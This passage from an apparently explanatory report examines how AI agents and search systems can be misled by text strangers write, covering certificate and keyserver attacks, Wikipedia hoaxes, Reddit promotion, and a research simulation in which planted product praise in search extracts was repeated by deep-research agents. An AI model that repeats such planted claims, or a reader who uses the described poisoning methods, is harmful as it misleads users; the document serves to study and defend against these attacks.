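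The attackers probably corrupted the directory that converts web addresses into the numerical addresses of servers, so that people who tried to visit a Google site reached an impostor. Browsers would normally give a warning because an impostor has no valid certificate for google.com, but this one had one. Browsers that received the certificate checked with DigiNotar's status service whether it was still valid, and the service's records contained 298,140 different internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues regard this as a very rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some old browsers never checked.

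Browsers accepted any authority on their lists for any name, so Google could not have protected these users by choosing a more careful authority for its own certificates. A break-in at a Dutch company exposed people in Iran who had probably never heard of it. Aas makes a similar point about fraudulent sites, whose owners can search thousands of authorities for a lax one. Suppose a browser trusts 1,000 authorities and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious break-in each year. The chance of at least one such break-in in a year is then 63%. The formulas for trust chains in the previous section lower trust as a chain gets longer, but they leave out this risk, which grows with the number of parties that can start a chain.

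DigiNotar also couldn't establish how much damage the intruder had done. Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that there might be others. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers, which also stored the logs of their own activity. Somebody had tampered with those logs, so a log with no suspicious entries couldn't rule out more rogue certificates. The software may also have been able to produce rogue certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as real ones. Under the standards for such systems, the only remedy was to revoke every certificate from the affected authorities, legitimate or not, and for software makers to remove those authorities from their lists of trusted authorities.

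### The keyserver flooding, 2019

The attack on PGP required no break-in, because anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key. PGP users find one another's keys through public directories called keyservers, most of which belonged to a network running software called SKS. Hansen, who took part in the design discussions in the early 1990s, recalls that the designers feared governments would force operators to replace people's keys. They therefore decided that a keyserver would never delete anything. Servers around the world regularly compared their directories, and a server that had lost an entry got it back from the others. As a result, neither a key's owner nor the operators could remove a signature once someone had added it.

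In June 2019 someone used this to attach nearly 150,000 signatures to Hansen's key. The other known victim was Gillmor, who had warned about one person holding many keys. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, he counted about 55,000 bogus signatures on his key, which had grown to 17 megabytes. GnuPG slowed almost to a halt when it processed either key. Checking Gillmor's signature on one labelled version of a software project took 145 seconds of processor time, instead of the usual time of much less than a second. Linux administrators use GnuPG to check signed software packages, and Hansen warned that an attacker who flooded a supplier's key could stop them from installing updates.

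By default, GnuPG gives no weight to signatures from strangers, however many there are, so the flood did not make it accept a false identity. The harm came from having to process all the signatures. According to Neal (2019), anyone who downloaded a flooded key had to fetch tens of megabytes instead of tens of kilobytes, and nobody could prevent such flooding without redesigning the keyservers.

Hansen says the PGP community had known of the weakness for well over a decade. Gillmor mentions tools for this kind of abuse that had been available for years, and an earlier flood of about 5,000 signatures on another developer's key. Hansen says the weakness went unfixed because nobody felt qualified to overhaul the software, every operator would have had to agree to an upgrade, and never deleting data was a founding goal that affected almost every part of the system. A contributor to the mailing-list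 thread *PGP Key Poisoner* rejects difficult code as an excuse, and argues that developers were right to work on replacements for the network instead of repairing it.

### Repairs and their limits

Name constraints are the most direct remedy for DigiNotar's ability to issue certificates for any domain on the web. When one authority delegates to another, it can list in the second authority's certificate the domains that authority may cover, and browsers then reject its certificates for any others. If DigiNotar had been limited to names ending in .nl, browsers would have rejected its certificate for google.com, but the intruder could still have impersonated Dutch banks and ministries. Name constraints also do little to limit a large commercial authority whose customers have domains of every kind.

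Certificate Transparency, which began at Google, instead makes certificates public. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to logs run by several organisations, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari help enforce this. MIT's course notes use the example of a bogus certificate for mit.edu. A browser accepts it only if it is in a log, and MIT has a monitor that checks the logs for its name. If the monitor and the browser receive the same version of the log, MIT will discover a certificate it never requested.

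The mathematics of these logs is meant to ensure that everyone sees the same thing. A log computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, for each certificate. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains at the top, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. If the log's operator changed or removed an old certificate, the top hash would no longer match the one that outsiders had recorded. Proving that a certificate is in the log takes only one hash for each level of the tree, or about 30 for a log of a billion certificates. According to Certificate Transparency's documentation, certificates can be added to a log but nobody can delete, modify or backdate them, a protection that DigiNotar's logs lacked.

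Logging does not stop a rogue certificate from working. If Certificate Transparency had existed in 2011, Google could have learned of the google.com certificate soon after it was issued instead of weeks later, but browsers would have accepted it in the meantime. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* says that such a system prevents covert misissuance and makes detection possible "at least in principle". Someone still has to check the logs for false certificates. According to Certificate Transparency's website, more than 2.5 billion certificates have been logged since 2013. That is far too many for people to read, so a small business that has never set up alerts for its own domain name may not notice a false certificate for it.

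Once someone notices a rogue certificate, the authority can revoke it, either by adding it to a published list or by reporting it as bad when a browser checks its status. This works only if browsers check and the authority knows which certificates to revoke. DigiNotar didn't know, so on 1 September 2011 it changed how its status service answered, which effectively revoked all the remaining rogue certificates, including those nobody had found.

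Revocation in PGP has an extra weakness. If Hansen's friend withdraws a signature from Hansen's key, the original stays and the friend's software adds a second signature cancelling it. People have to download the updated key to learn of the change. Gillmor points out that GnuPG usually couldn't import his flooded key, so its users might have missed a notice that he had revoked it.

The fix for the keyservers was to stop accepting strangers' additions. Hansen and Gillmor both recommended a new server, keys.openpgp.org, which distributes no third-party signatures. It also withholds the name and email address on a key until the owner of the address agrees to publish them. Flooding a key there is pointless, but users also can't get the signatures that make up the web of trust from that server. *PGP Key Poisoner* mentions that after a GnuPG update that summer, users reported that they still needed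 third-party signatures from keyservers.

### What carries over to agents

Limits on scope carry over well to agents. An agent could accept the library's maker as an authority only on its own library and on which account posted which comment. The agent would then not trust a claim about an unrelated product just because it appeared on the maker's site. However, a stranger's comment about the library would still fall within the allowed scope, just as a rogue certificate for a Dutch bank would fall within a limit to .nl names, so the agent also needs to know which words are the maker's own.

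Wikis and code hosts already keep public histories of who changed what, but these are harder to monitor for falsehoods than certificate logs are. Google can recognise a bogus google.com certificate immediately because it knows which certificates it ordered. Nobody has a comparable list of the true statements about a database library, so someone has to read and judge each claim. Detection may also come too late, because an agent can install a package seconds after reading about it.

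For revocation to work, an agent has to remember where it got a claim. Software can look up a certificate again because it has a serial number and an expiry date, but a sentence copied into an agent's notes usually has neither. If a moderator deletes the comment about the timeout setting, the agent won't find out unless it stored the comment's address and goes back to check.

The maker of the library could also copy the new keyserver by giving agents a version of the manual without comments. This would block useful corrections along with false advice. One of the more helpful comments under Hansen's post suggests a compromise for PGP called attested certifications, in which a keyserver distributes a stranger's signature only after the key's owner approves it. A documentation site could do the same by showing agents only the comments a maintainer has endorsed. An agent would then have some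 reason to rely on them, though endorsing them would take the maintainer's time.

Flooding can harm agents too, even if they give strangers' text no weight. GnuPG ignored the bogus signatures when checking who owned a key, but still became unusable. An agent that reads a page with thousands of junk comments has to fit them into its context before it can discount them, and a page-reading tool with a size limit may cut off the text the agent needs.

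The biggest difference is that a sentence has no key. An author can sign a sentence, but the signature is valid only for the exact text, and agents constantly shorten, translate and paraphrase what they read. Once a helper agent summarizes a signed page, the author's signature no longer matches anything in the main agent's context. The helper could sign its own summary, and designs such as *NostrAgent* already propose giving agents keys. The main agent would then know which helper wrote the summary, but would still have to trust that helper to report the page correctly.

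Signing every comment would still not show that the comments are correct. GitHub can settle which key belongs to github.com because it decides which keys its servers use. A commenter can't settle whether a timeout setting still works in the latest version, because that depends on the software.

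## Comments and wiki edits on reputable sites

A stranger's comment can mislead an agent only if the agent finds it, reads it and uses its claim in an answer or action. Since 2025, two groups of researchers have measured how often AI search systems rely on text that outsiders can write, and one has also tested what happens when that text is false.

### How often answers cite pages that are easy to write to

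A generative search engine, such as ChatGPT with web search switched on, answers a question and cites the web pages it used. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) rates these citations by "content-injection barrier", which is how hard it would be for an attacker to publish on the cited site, and bases the rating on the type of publisher. Platforms such as Reddit and X have a low barrier because anyone can register and post, and personal blogs are also rated low. News organisations and companies have a medium barrier because they have some editorial process, and universities and governments have a high one. All the questions in the study were about political parties, so official party sites got their own categories.

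In September 2025 the researchers asked three systems 280 questions about American and Japanese parties, five times each. Low-barrier sites received 30.9% of the citations in Gemini's answers about the United States and 19.9% in its answers about Japan. They received 7.2% in the answers about Japan from OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper's introduction puts low-barrier sources at about 30% of citations, but of the country-wide shares the paper gives for individual systems, only Gemini's share for the United States is close to that.

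*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) reports a new round of answers collected in May 2026. Low-barrier sites made up 12.9% of Gemini's citations for the United States and 17.2% for Japan, but at most 0.1% of GPT-5's for either country. GPT-5 mostly cited the website of the political party it was asked about, and Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on news sites and other medium-barrier sources. It isn't clear why the low-barrier shares fell, because the questions, some of the parties and the version of Gemini had all changed since the first round. Telling the systems about the user's political views made almost no difference to the kinds of site they cited.

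GPT-5's result also shows that a system can cite sources in different proportions from those a search engine returns. Mochizuki and Noguchi compared each system's citations with the top ten results from an ordinary search engine. The share of party websites in GPT-5's citations differed from the share in those results by 22 to 50 percentage points on average, depending on the country and the party. The comparison is approximate because nobody outside the companies can see which results the systems received.

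The barrier describes a publisher, so it is only a rough guide to individual sentences. A stranger's comment under the database manual would not count as low-barrier, because a company runs the site. A personal blog counts as low-barrier even though outsiders can't edit it, and an attacker who started a new blog would still have to get a search engine to show it. A lower share of low-barrier citations is also not always better. Mochizuki and Noguchi point out that a political party or a manufacturer may publish only flattering material about itself, and that an answer about a product should draw on independent reviews as well as the maker's website.

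### Pages that keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues tested whether one comment could mislead deep-research agents, even though these agents split a question into many web searches before writing a long report with citations. The researchers wrote 176 questions on 11 topics, such as the best antivirus software, how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract, and where to get brunch in Detroit. They chose topics on which people often consult forums and manipulation could be profitable, so the results aren't representative of web searches in general.

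They ran the questions through three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages from eight platforms of user-generated content made up 18.7%, 16.7% and 23.4% of what these agents retrieved, respectively, and more than half of those pages came from Reddit. With commercial products, researchers can see only the citations in the finished report. User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). OpenAI's figure is consistent with the one for GPT-5 in the political studies. Its agent may still read Reddit regularly, since an agent can take an idea from a page without citing it.

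An attacker cares less about the total than about whether the same page turns up for many different questions. Zhang and colleagues call this a page's recurrence:

recurrence of a page = (questions in the cluster for which the agent retrieves the page) ÷ (all questions in the cluster)

Recurrence is the share of a cluster's questions for which an agent retrieves a given page, so a page retrieved for 3 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 0.27. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1. For each of the three open agents, at least 10 of the 11 clusters contained a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. The exception was the cluster on weight-loss supplements, where STORM retrieved one such page and the other two agents retrieved none. The researchers suggest that health authorities and similar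 sites dominate the search results there. Gemini's reports cited 102 recurring user-generated pages, with at least one in every cluster.

The many searches behind a report often lead back to the same few threads. The agent won't necessarily believe or use a page that keeps appearing, and the researchers ran a separate experiment to test whether it does.

### An attack on a simulated web

Posting false recommendations on Reddit would have misled real people, so the researchers built a program, GEOSTORM, that sits between an agent and its search service. The agent searches the live web, and if the results include a page the researchers have targeted, GEOSTORM adds a short text to the copy the agent receives. The real page stays unchanged. If the search doesn't return a targeted page, GEOSTORM adds nothing.

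The added text praised something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin or a dating app for divorced men. It contained no instructions for the AI, so this was a premise attack. In the main test, the text was about 13 words long, and the program attached it to the roughly 25-word extract that a search engine shows under each result. Reddit blocks simple requests for its pages, so these agents normally see only that extract of a Reddit thread.

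For each run, the researchers recorded whether the planted text reached the agent (exposure), whether the report cited the page, and whether the report mentioned the invented product. No report mentioned the product without exposure, so the overall rate is a product of two others:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention, given exposure)

With one target page per cluster, the text reached Co-STORM in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs mentioned the product, which the researchers had made up. Together, these rates mean that 30.7% of all Co-STORM's reports mentioned it. Changing how an agent selects pages could lower the first rate, and using a more sceptical model could lower the second.

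According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cite the attacker's content. That range is the share of reports that mentioned the product when the agent had been exposed to the attacker's content. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the product.

| Test | Agent | Text reached the agent | Report mentions the product, given exposure | Report mentions the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
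| One page, search extract | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Three pages, search extract | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Three pages, full text | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

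Co-STORM cited the target page in every run in which the planted text reached it, because it adds every search extract to its notes without filtering. A citation in its reports therefore shows where a claim came from, but doesn't show that the agent evaluated the claim. OmniThink was the most resistant because it keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which sometimes excluded the planted text.

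The main test favored the attacker by assuming that the search engine would include the attacker's sentence in a 25-word extract, which no commenter can count on. In the full-text test, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 words of promotion at the very end, where an agent is most likely to cut the text off. The planted words made up at most 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved. The rate of mention given exposure was still only 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in the three-page test on extracts, so an agent can repeat a single false recommendation even when it appears in a long, mostly honest thread.

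Both tests probably overstate how often a real attacker would reach the agent, because the researchers chose their targets from the pages each agent had retrieved in earlier runs without an attack. An outsider would have to guess those pages from ordinary searches, which may return different ones.

Some topics were much easier to attack than others. Once exposed, STORM always recommended the invented roadside-assistance company but never the invented cryptocurrency, though each rate comes from only a few runs. The researchers suspect that an unfamiliar breakdown service fits easily into a discussion of such services, while a model is less likely to accept a cryptocurrency it doesn't recognize.

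They then tested a topic with more at stake, using 460 questions from forums about supplements and similar substances, many of which the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. They planted praise for a compound that doesn't exist. The text reached Co-STORM 99 times, and 46 reports mentioned the compound. That is 10% of all the reports but 46% of those in which the agent saw the text, close to the rate in the main test. The overall figure is lower because the questions were more varied, so the target pages came up less often. A mention was not always a full recommendation. In the paper's sample report, the agent wrote that some users had switched to the compound and got better results.

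All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A stronger model might be less likely to rely on a single source about an unknown product, but this experiment didn't test one. The researchers didn't attack the OpenAI or Gemini products, because that would have meant putting false text on the live web. They also didn't measure how long a planted comment would last before a moderator removed it.

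### Defences inside the agent

The most obvious defence is to ignore all user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM and reran all 176 questions. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. Another language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

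According to the abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak evidence for that. The researchers doubt the measure too, since they think the scores mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes. A fluent report on brunch in Detroit could get a 4 even if the restaurants it recommends are bad. They argue for keeping user posts mainly because forums contain first-hand experience that official sources lack. That's plausible for restaurants and cancelled contracts, but they didn't check whether blocking made the advice worse.

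A list of blocked platforms also misses comments on other sites. One of the paper's sample reports cites Xfinity's own customer forum, which is not among the eight platforms. That forum is the same kind of page as the comment thread under the database manual.

A finer filter would remove only the poisoned text. Earlier attacks on AI search often used computer-optimised strings of words that read like gibberish. Defenders could catch these by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 poisoned extracts with 300 clean ones of similar length and found that the poisoned ones had lower perplexity, because an AI had written the promotional text and it was smoother than what people usually post on Reddit. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore remove honest comments and keep the advertising. Discarding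 the most predictable text instead doesn't help much. Given one poisoned and one clean extract, the three versions of this filter they tested would pick out the poisoned one between 62% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A language model could instead read each extract and look for signs of manipulation. The researchers calculated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of times the agents call a model, which seems manageable. They didn't report how many poisoned extracts this check would catch. They warn that any such classifier will sometimes discard a real customer's comment that names a brand.

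Their last defence was to check the finished report for anything odd. They compared each poisoned report with a clean one on the same question and found them very similar, averaging 0.86 for Co-STORM on a scale where 1 means identical. Clean reports on different questions from the same cluster averaged 0.72. This comparison makes the attack look stealthier than it should, because two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. A better baseline would have been two clean runs of the same question. Still, a check of overall similarity seems unlikely to work, since the attack changes only a sentence or two in a report of about 550 words, and a real defender has no clean copy to compare it with.

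### What Wikipedia's editors catch

If agents can't recognise false comments, they depend on people to remove them. Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that language models "export their trust to external content moderation strategies". In the terms used earlier, an agent that believes a Reddit comment has referral trust in Reddit's moderators. That trust would be reasonable if moderators reviewed the comment before the agent read it.

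Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 Wikipedia articles about people, places or events that didn't exist. Volunteers review 80% of new Wikipedia articles within an hour of their creation, in a process called patrol. After patrol, editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour and 92% within a day, but about 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had an even chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year.

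These are good results for an encyclopedia written by volunteers, but an attacker can keep trying. If each false article has an independent 8% chance of lasting a day, then posting ten from separate accounts gives a 57% chance that at least one lasts that long. The figures also leave out hoaxes that nobody has found yet.

Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily readers tended to survive for less time, but the relationship was weak, and 24 hoaxes received more than 10,000 views each. Readers may become a weaker safeguard as more of them are AI agents, because an agent that reads a false article doesn't normally report it.

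People are not very good at spotting a hoax from the page alone. Kumar and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of articles, one real and one invented, and asked them to pick the hoax without looking anything up. They were right 66% of the time, and well-formatted hoaxes tended to fool them. A simple machine-learning program was right on 86% of the same pairs, using information the people lacked, including the author's previous edits and how often other articles had mentioned the subject. The experiment predates AI agents, but it is a strong argument for giving them a text's provenance along with the text.

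All of this concerns whole articles, but someone who wants to mislead an agent would more likely add a false sentence to a real one. Kumar and colleagues left such sentences out because Wikipedia has no way of tagging them. The best-known case dates from 2005, when the journalist John Seigenthaler discovered that the Wikipedia article about him falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy (Techdirt, *Content Moderation Case Study*, 2020).

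Small experiments that planted false statements in Wikipedia have had mixed results. According to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006), professor Alexander Halavais planted obscure errors, and volunteers removed every one within three hours. The following year, for *Fibs in Wikipedia*, Magnus added invented details to articles on philosophers. Editors did not fix a made-up volume of poetry by Bertrand Russell or a claim that René Descartes had been a Freemason. Magnus repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and got "surprisingly similar results".

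Errors can last much longer when they come with a respectable source. Researchers who traced Wikipedia citations of retracted scientific papers found that editors took a median of 228 days to correct them in the physical sciences. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives medians of about five years for the health sciences and more than seven for the life sciences. Nobody need have acted in bad faith. The citation was fine when an editor added it, but no one went back to check it. Certificate revocation has the same problem.

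### A decade of invented Russian history

The longest deceptions exploit the reputation an editor builds up. From 2012 to 2022, a Chinese Wikipedia editor using the name Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles about medieval Russia, full of wars, princes and a silver mine that never existed. She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University, but she was a housewife who read neither Russian nor English and filled the gaps with translation software and her imagination.

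Her articles passed the usual checks because they had citations. Other editors checked that articles cited sources and weren't obviously copied, but they rarely opened an obscure Russian book to see whether it supported the text. Some of the cited editions didn't exist. She also ran a small Sybil attack, using at least four other accounts to back her up, one of which posed as a doctoral student in Russian history. In early 2022, a veteran editor gave her an award for her work.

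A novelist called Yifan exposed Zhemao a few months later. He wanted to use the silver mine in a book, noticed that the Russian Wikipedia had little or nothing on the subject, and asked Russian speakers to check the references. An agent could do the same by opening the cited sources and comparing the article with versions in other languages. Checking the author's record wouldn't have helped, because Zhemao's was excellent. Author history was a useful clue in Kumar and colleagues' data because most hoaxers had opened an account just to write the hoax, but it's a poor defence against someone prepared to spend years on a hoax.

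### Review before publication

Several language editions of Wikipedia use a system called FlaggedRevs, which sorts editors into trusted and untrusted groups. Newcomers and people without accounts start out as untrusted. When an untrusted editor changes an article, ordinary readers keep seeing the last approved version until a trusted editor has reviewed the change.

*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) examined 17 large Wikipedia language editions that had adopted a system for reviewing edits before publication. The system was very effective at keeping poor edits from becoming visible. Many communities have resisted this kind of review because they expect it to drive newcomers away and exhaust the reviewers. The study found some sign that people without accounts contributed less, but the effects on the amount and quality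 of work were moderate at most.

This is about as close as a wiki comes to having a maintainer merge a correction. An agent that fetches the public version of such an article benefits automatically. But the review is fairly shallow. It is meant to catch vandalism and obvious mistakes, so a well-written false sentence with a plausible reference could pass. Editors with accounts also become trusted automatically once they meet their community's thresholds, so Zhemao would probably have needed no approval for most of her decade of editing.

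### Reddit's moderators and paid promotion

Volunteers run each community on Reddit, and most comments appear immediately. Companies were exploiting this before they began targeting chatbots. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes how marketers used software and accounts they had bought to place product mentions in threads, because Google ranks Reddit highly. Reddit users had found that a new post could appear near the top of Google's results within minutes, which leaves moderators very little time to act.

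By June 2026 the target had become AI search. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, saying that companies were using the subreddit to influence AI answers. Members could still discuss these subjects in dedicated weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026).

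Zhang and colleagues write that some communities changed their rules after a draft of their paper became public. The draft doesn't seem to have caused the r/biohackers ban, because 404 Media covered the ban a week before it covered the study. But the ban does show that companies already do something similar to the simulated attack.

Limiting a topic to one weekly thread gives moderators a single page to watch and leaves each thread less time to rise in search rankings before the next replaces it. But it also means that any comment moderators miss is on the page an agent is most likely to find. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

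Promotion that looks like conversation is harder to moderate. The r/biohackers moderator told 404 Media about a user who asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After others had replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking. The moderator believed the app's makers were behind it and deleted the thread. Someone reviewing the post before publication would have seen only a health question, so to stop this, a site would have to review edits as well.

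The text in the simulation was shorter still. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can't tell a planted restaurant tip from a real customer's by its content, and can hardly ban people from recommending restaurants. A Reddit spokesperson said the company has spent 20 years detecting fake accounts and coordinated manipulation, and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. That check might stop a network of bots, but it wouldn't stop someone a company pays to write thirteen words.

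### Circular citation

A false claim becomes much harder to remove once other publications have copied it. Wikipedia's article on its reliability gives an example. In July 2008 a 17-year-old student added a private joke to the entry on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, saying that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". The name stayed for six years. Hundreds of websites, several newspapers and a few books from university presses repeated it, and Wikipedia later cited one of the newspapers as a source for the name.

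This is circular citation, and it takes four steps:

1. Someone adds an unsupported claim to a wiki.
2. A journalist or author reads it there and repeats it without naming the wiki.
3. A wiki editor looking for a source finds the newspaper or book and adds it as a reference.
4. Later readers see a claim with a reputable citation, and it seems to have been properly checked.

Each person after the first may have acted in good faith. The wiki editor found a published source for an unsourced statement, as editors are supposed to do. But the newspaper added no evidence, because its only source was the wiki.

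The loop removes the signs that would otherwise warn an agent that a stranger wrote the text. A claim that an anonymous teenager added to Wikipedia now also appears in a newspaper, which has a medium content-injection barrier, and in a university press book. An agent that cross-checks sources will find the claim in all three places and may count three confirmations, though they all come from the same edit. Blocking Wikipedia wouldn't help, since the newspaper and the book would still contain the claim. The agent's own report could become another copy if its user published it.

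Comparing dates often reveals the loop. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article with its date, so anyone can see when a sentence first appeared. If the phrase "Brazilian aardvark" was in the wiki years before the newspaper article it cites was published, the newspaper can't be its source. Software could automate this comparison for any wiki with a public history, but the agent would have to look up the history separately, because a fetched page normally shows only the latest version. The comparison isn't possible on sites that let people edit their posts without keeping the earlier text.

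## Search ranking as a sign of trustworthiness

An agent usually reaches a comment thread or a wiki article through a search engine, so the engine's ranking affects which false claims the agent reads. A high rank can also look like an endorsement, because a page that comes first out of billions seems to have passed some kind of test. John, Yu and colleagues point out in *deSEO* that people who would be wary of a link in an unsolicited email often click on search results without hesitation. According to *Topical TrustRank*, people look only at the first screen of results for most queries, which typically holds ten.

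Search engines keep their exact formulas secret to make manipulation harder. The best-known factors are how well a page's words match the query and how many other pages link to it, and neither measures whether the page is true. In Jøsang's terms, an agent can reasonably have referral trust in a search engine to find pages about connection timeouts. If it also treats the ranking as support for a page's advice, it is assuming that the people who linked to the page were real, independent of each other, and had judged that advice.

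### How links pass on a score

PageRank, the link-based rule that made Google's name, treats a link as a vote whose weight depends on the voter's own score. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula:

score of page p = α × (sum, over every page q that links to p, of q's score ÷ number of links on q) + (1 − α) ÷ N

N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. The score is roughly the share of time a reader would spend on page p if they followed a random link 85% of the time and jumped to a random page otherwise.

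TrustRank changes only the last term. A person inspects a few pages and picks out the good ones, called seeds. The seeds share the 1 − α, and every other page can gain trust only through links. This relies on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call "approximate isolation", meaning that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because honest authors have little reason to. They note an exception for good but unmoderated message boards, where spammers can post links to their own pages and the board then passes trust to spam.

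For example, suppose the whole web has five pages, and the database manual page is TrustRank's only seed. The manual page links to the maker's installation guide and reference page, which both link back to it. A commenter has added a link from the manual page to a replacement package's page, which has no outgoing links. The fifth page belongs to another stranger and has no links to or from it.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | PageRank, comment link ignored | TrustRank, comment link ignored |
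|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual page | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.292 | 0.541 |
| Installation guide | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.154 | 0.230 |
| Reference page | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.154 | 0.230 |
| Replacement package | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Page with no links | 0.030 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |

When the comment link counts, both rules give the replacement package the same score as the maker's installation guide. The maker wrote two of the manual page's links and a stranger wrote the third, but the formula divides the page's score equally among them. This division limits the damage on pages with many links, since each link on a page with a hundred links passes on only a hundredth of the score. Gyöngyi and colleagues justify the division by arguing that people tend to take less care over each link when they add many.

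Researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. One of them examined 1,250 candidate seed sites by hand and accepted 178, each with an identifiable authority, such as a university or a company, controlling its content. They divided the PageRank and TrustRank rankings into 20 groups each, with 86 sites in the top group and 665 in the next, and compared them using 748 sites that the same researcher had classified. Almost 20% of the classified sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while TrustRank had virtually no spam in its top five groups.

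The evaluation left out 22 sites that host personal web pages, because so many people wrote for each site, without central control, that the researcher couldn't call the whole site good or bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues note that scoring individual pages would avoid this problem. The problem would remain, though, on any page where both the owner and a stranger have written.

### Marking strangers' links

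Search engines can discount links posted in comments if the site marks them. In 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to recognise "nofollow", which a site can attach to a link to show that it doesn't endorse the linked page. In 2019 Google added "ugc" for links in user-generated content, and began to treat both marks as hints instead of strict rules. If the search engine ignores a marked link, the replacement package's score drops to that of a page nobody has linked to, as in the right-hand columns of the table.

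These marks protect the ranking of other pages, but the manual page still comes up for the same searches with the stranger's comment on it. The mark could help an agent, since it shows that the maker's software identified the link as added by a stranger, but a tool that converts the page to plain text will normally discard it. A commenter who only wants an agent to believe that a setting no longer works doesn't need to include a link.

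### Fake voters

Someone who can't get a link from a respected page can create pages that link to one another, which is a Sybil attack. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation rule can resist such attacks. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves their reputations unchanged, so that only the pattern of links or ratings matters.

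Symmetry makes a ranking rule vulnerable to fake users. Suppose 1,000 honest users rate one another, and an attacker creates 1,000 fake users who rate one another in exactly the same pattern. A symmetric rule gives the top fake user the same score as the top honest one. PageRank is symmetric because it gives every page the same starting share.

Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which asymmetric rules, which treat some participants as special, can resist Sybil attacks, but asymmetry alone isn't enough. TrustRank is asymmetric because it starts from chosen seeds, and an attacker's pages gain nothing if no trusted page links to them. But an attacker who already has one good link can keep the trust circulating among their own pages. In the five-page example, if the owner of the replacement package adds one new page and the two pages link only to each other, the package's TrustRank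 score rises from 0.082 to 0.295, slightly higher than the manual page's.

A rule based on maximum flow prevents this. It treats links as pipes of limited capacity and scores a page by the most that could flow to it from a chosen starting point. Everything that reaches the package has to pass through the single comment link, so extra pages behind that link can't raise the package's score. But each extra page can receive its own score, so an agent that counts how many sources agree could still count the attacker several times, even if it scored each source sensibly.

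Ranking methods that resist spam can undervalue good sites, because someone has to choose the trusted sites they start from, called the seed set. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites in the AltaVista data had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave those outside the seed set a score of zero, however good they were. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) analyses this as a trade-off between resisting spam and avoiding distortion of the ranking. Traupman describes the other main approach, which is to make each new identity harder to create, for instance by requiring a puzzle that is difficult for software to solve.

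### Poisoned search results, 2010 to 2013

Criminals also exploited websites that already had a good reputation. John and colleagues examined a campaign that began in August 2010 and ran for about ten weeks on more than 5,000 legitimate websites. The attackers broke into the sites, probably through old flaws in their online-shop software, and added tens of millions of pages on popular search terms. Clicking on one of these pages led visitors to a fake virus scan that tried to frighten them into installing malicious software.

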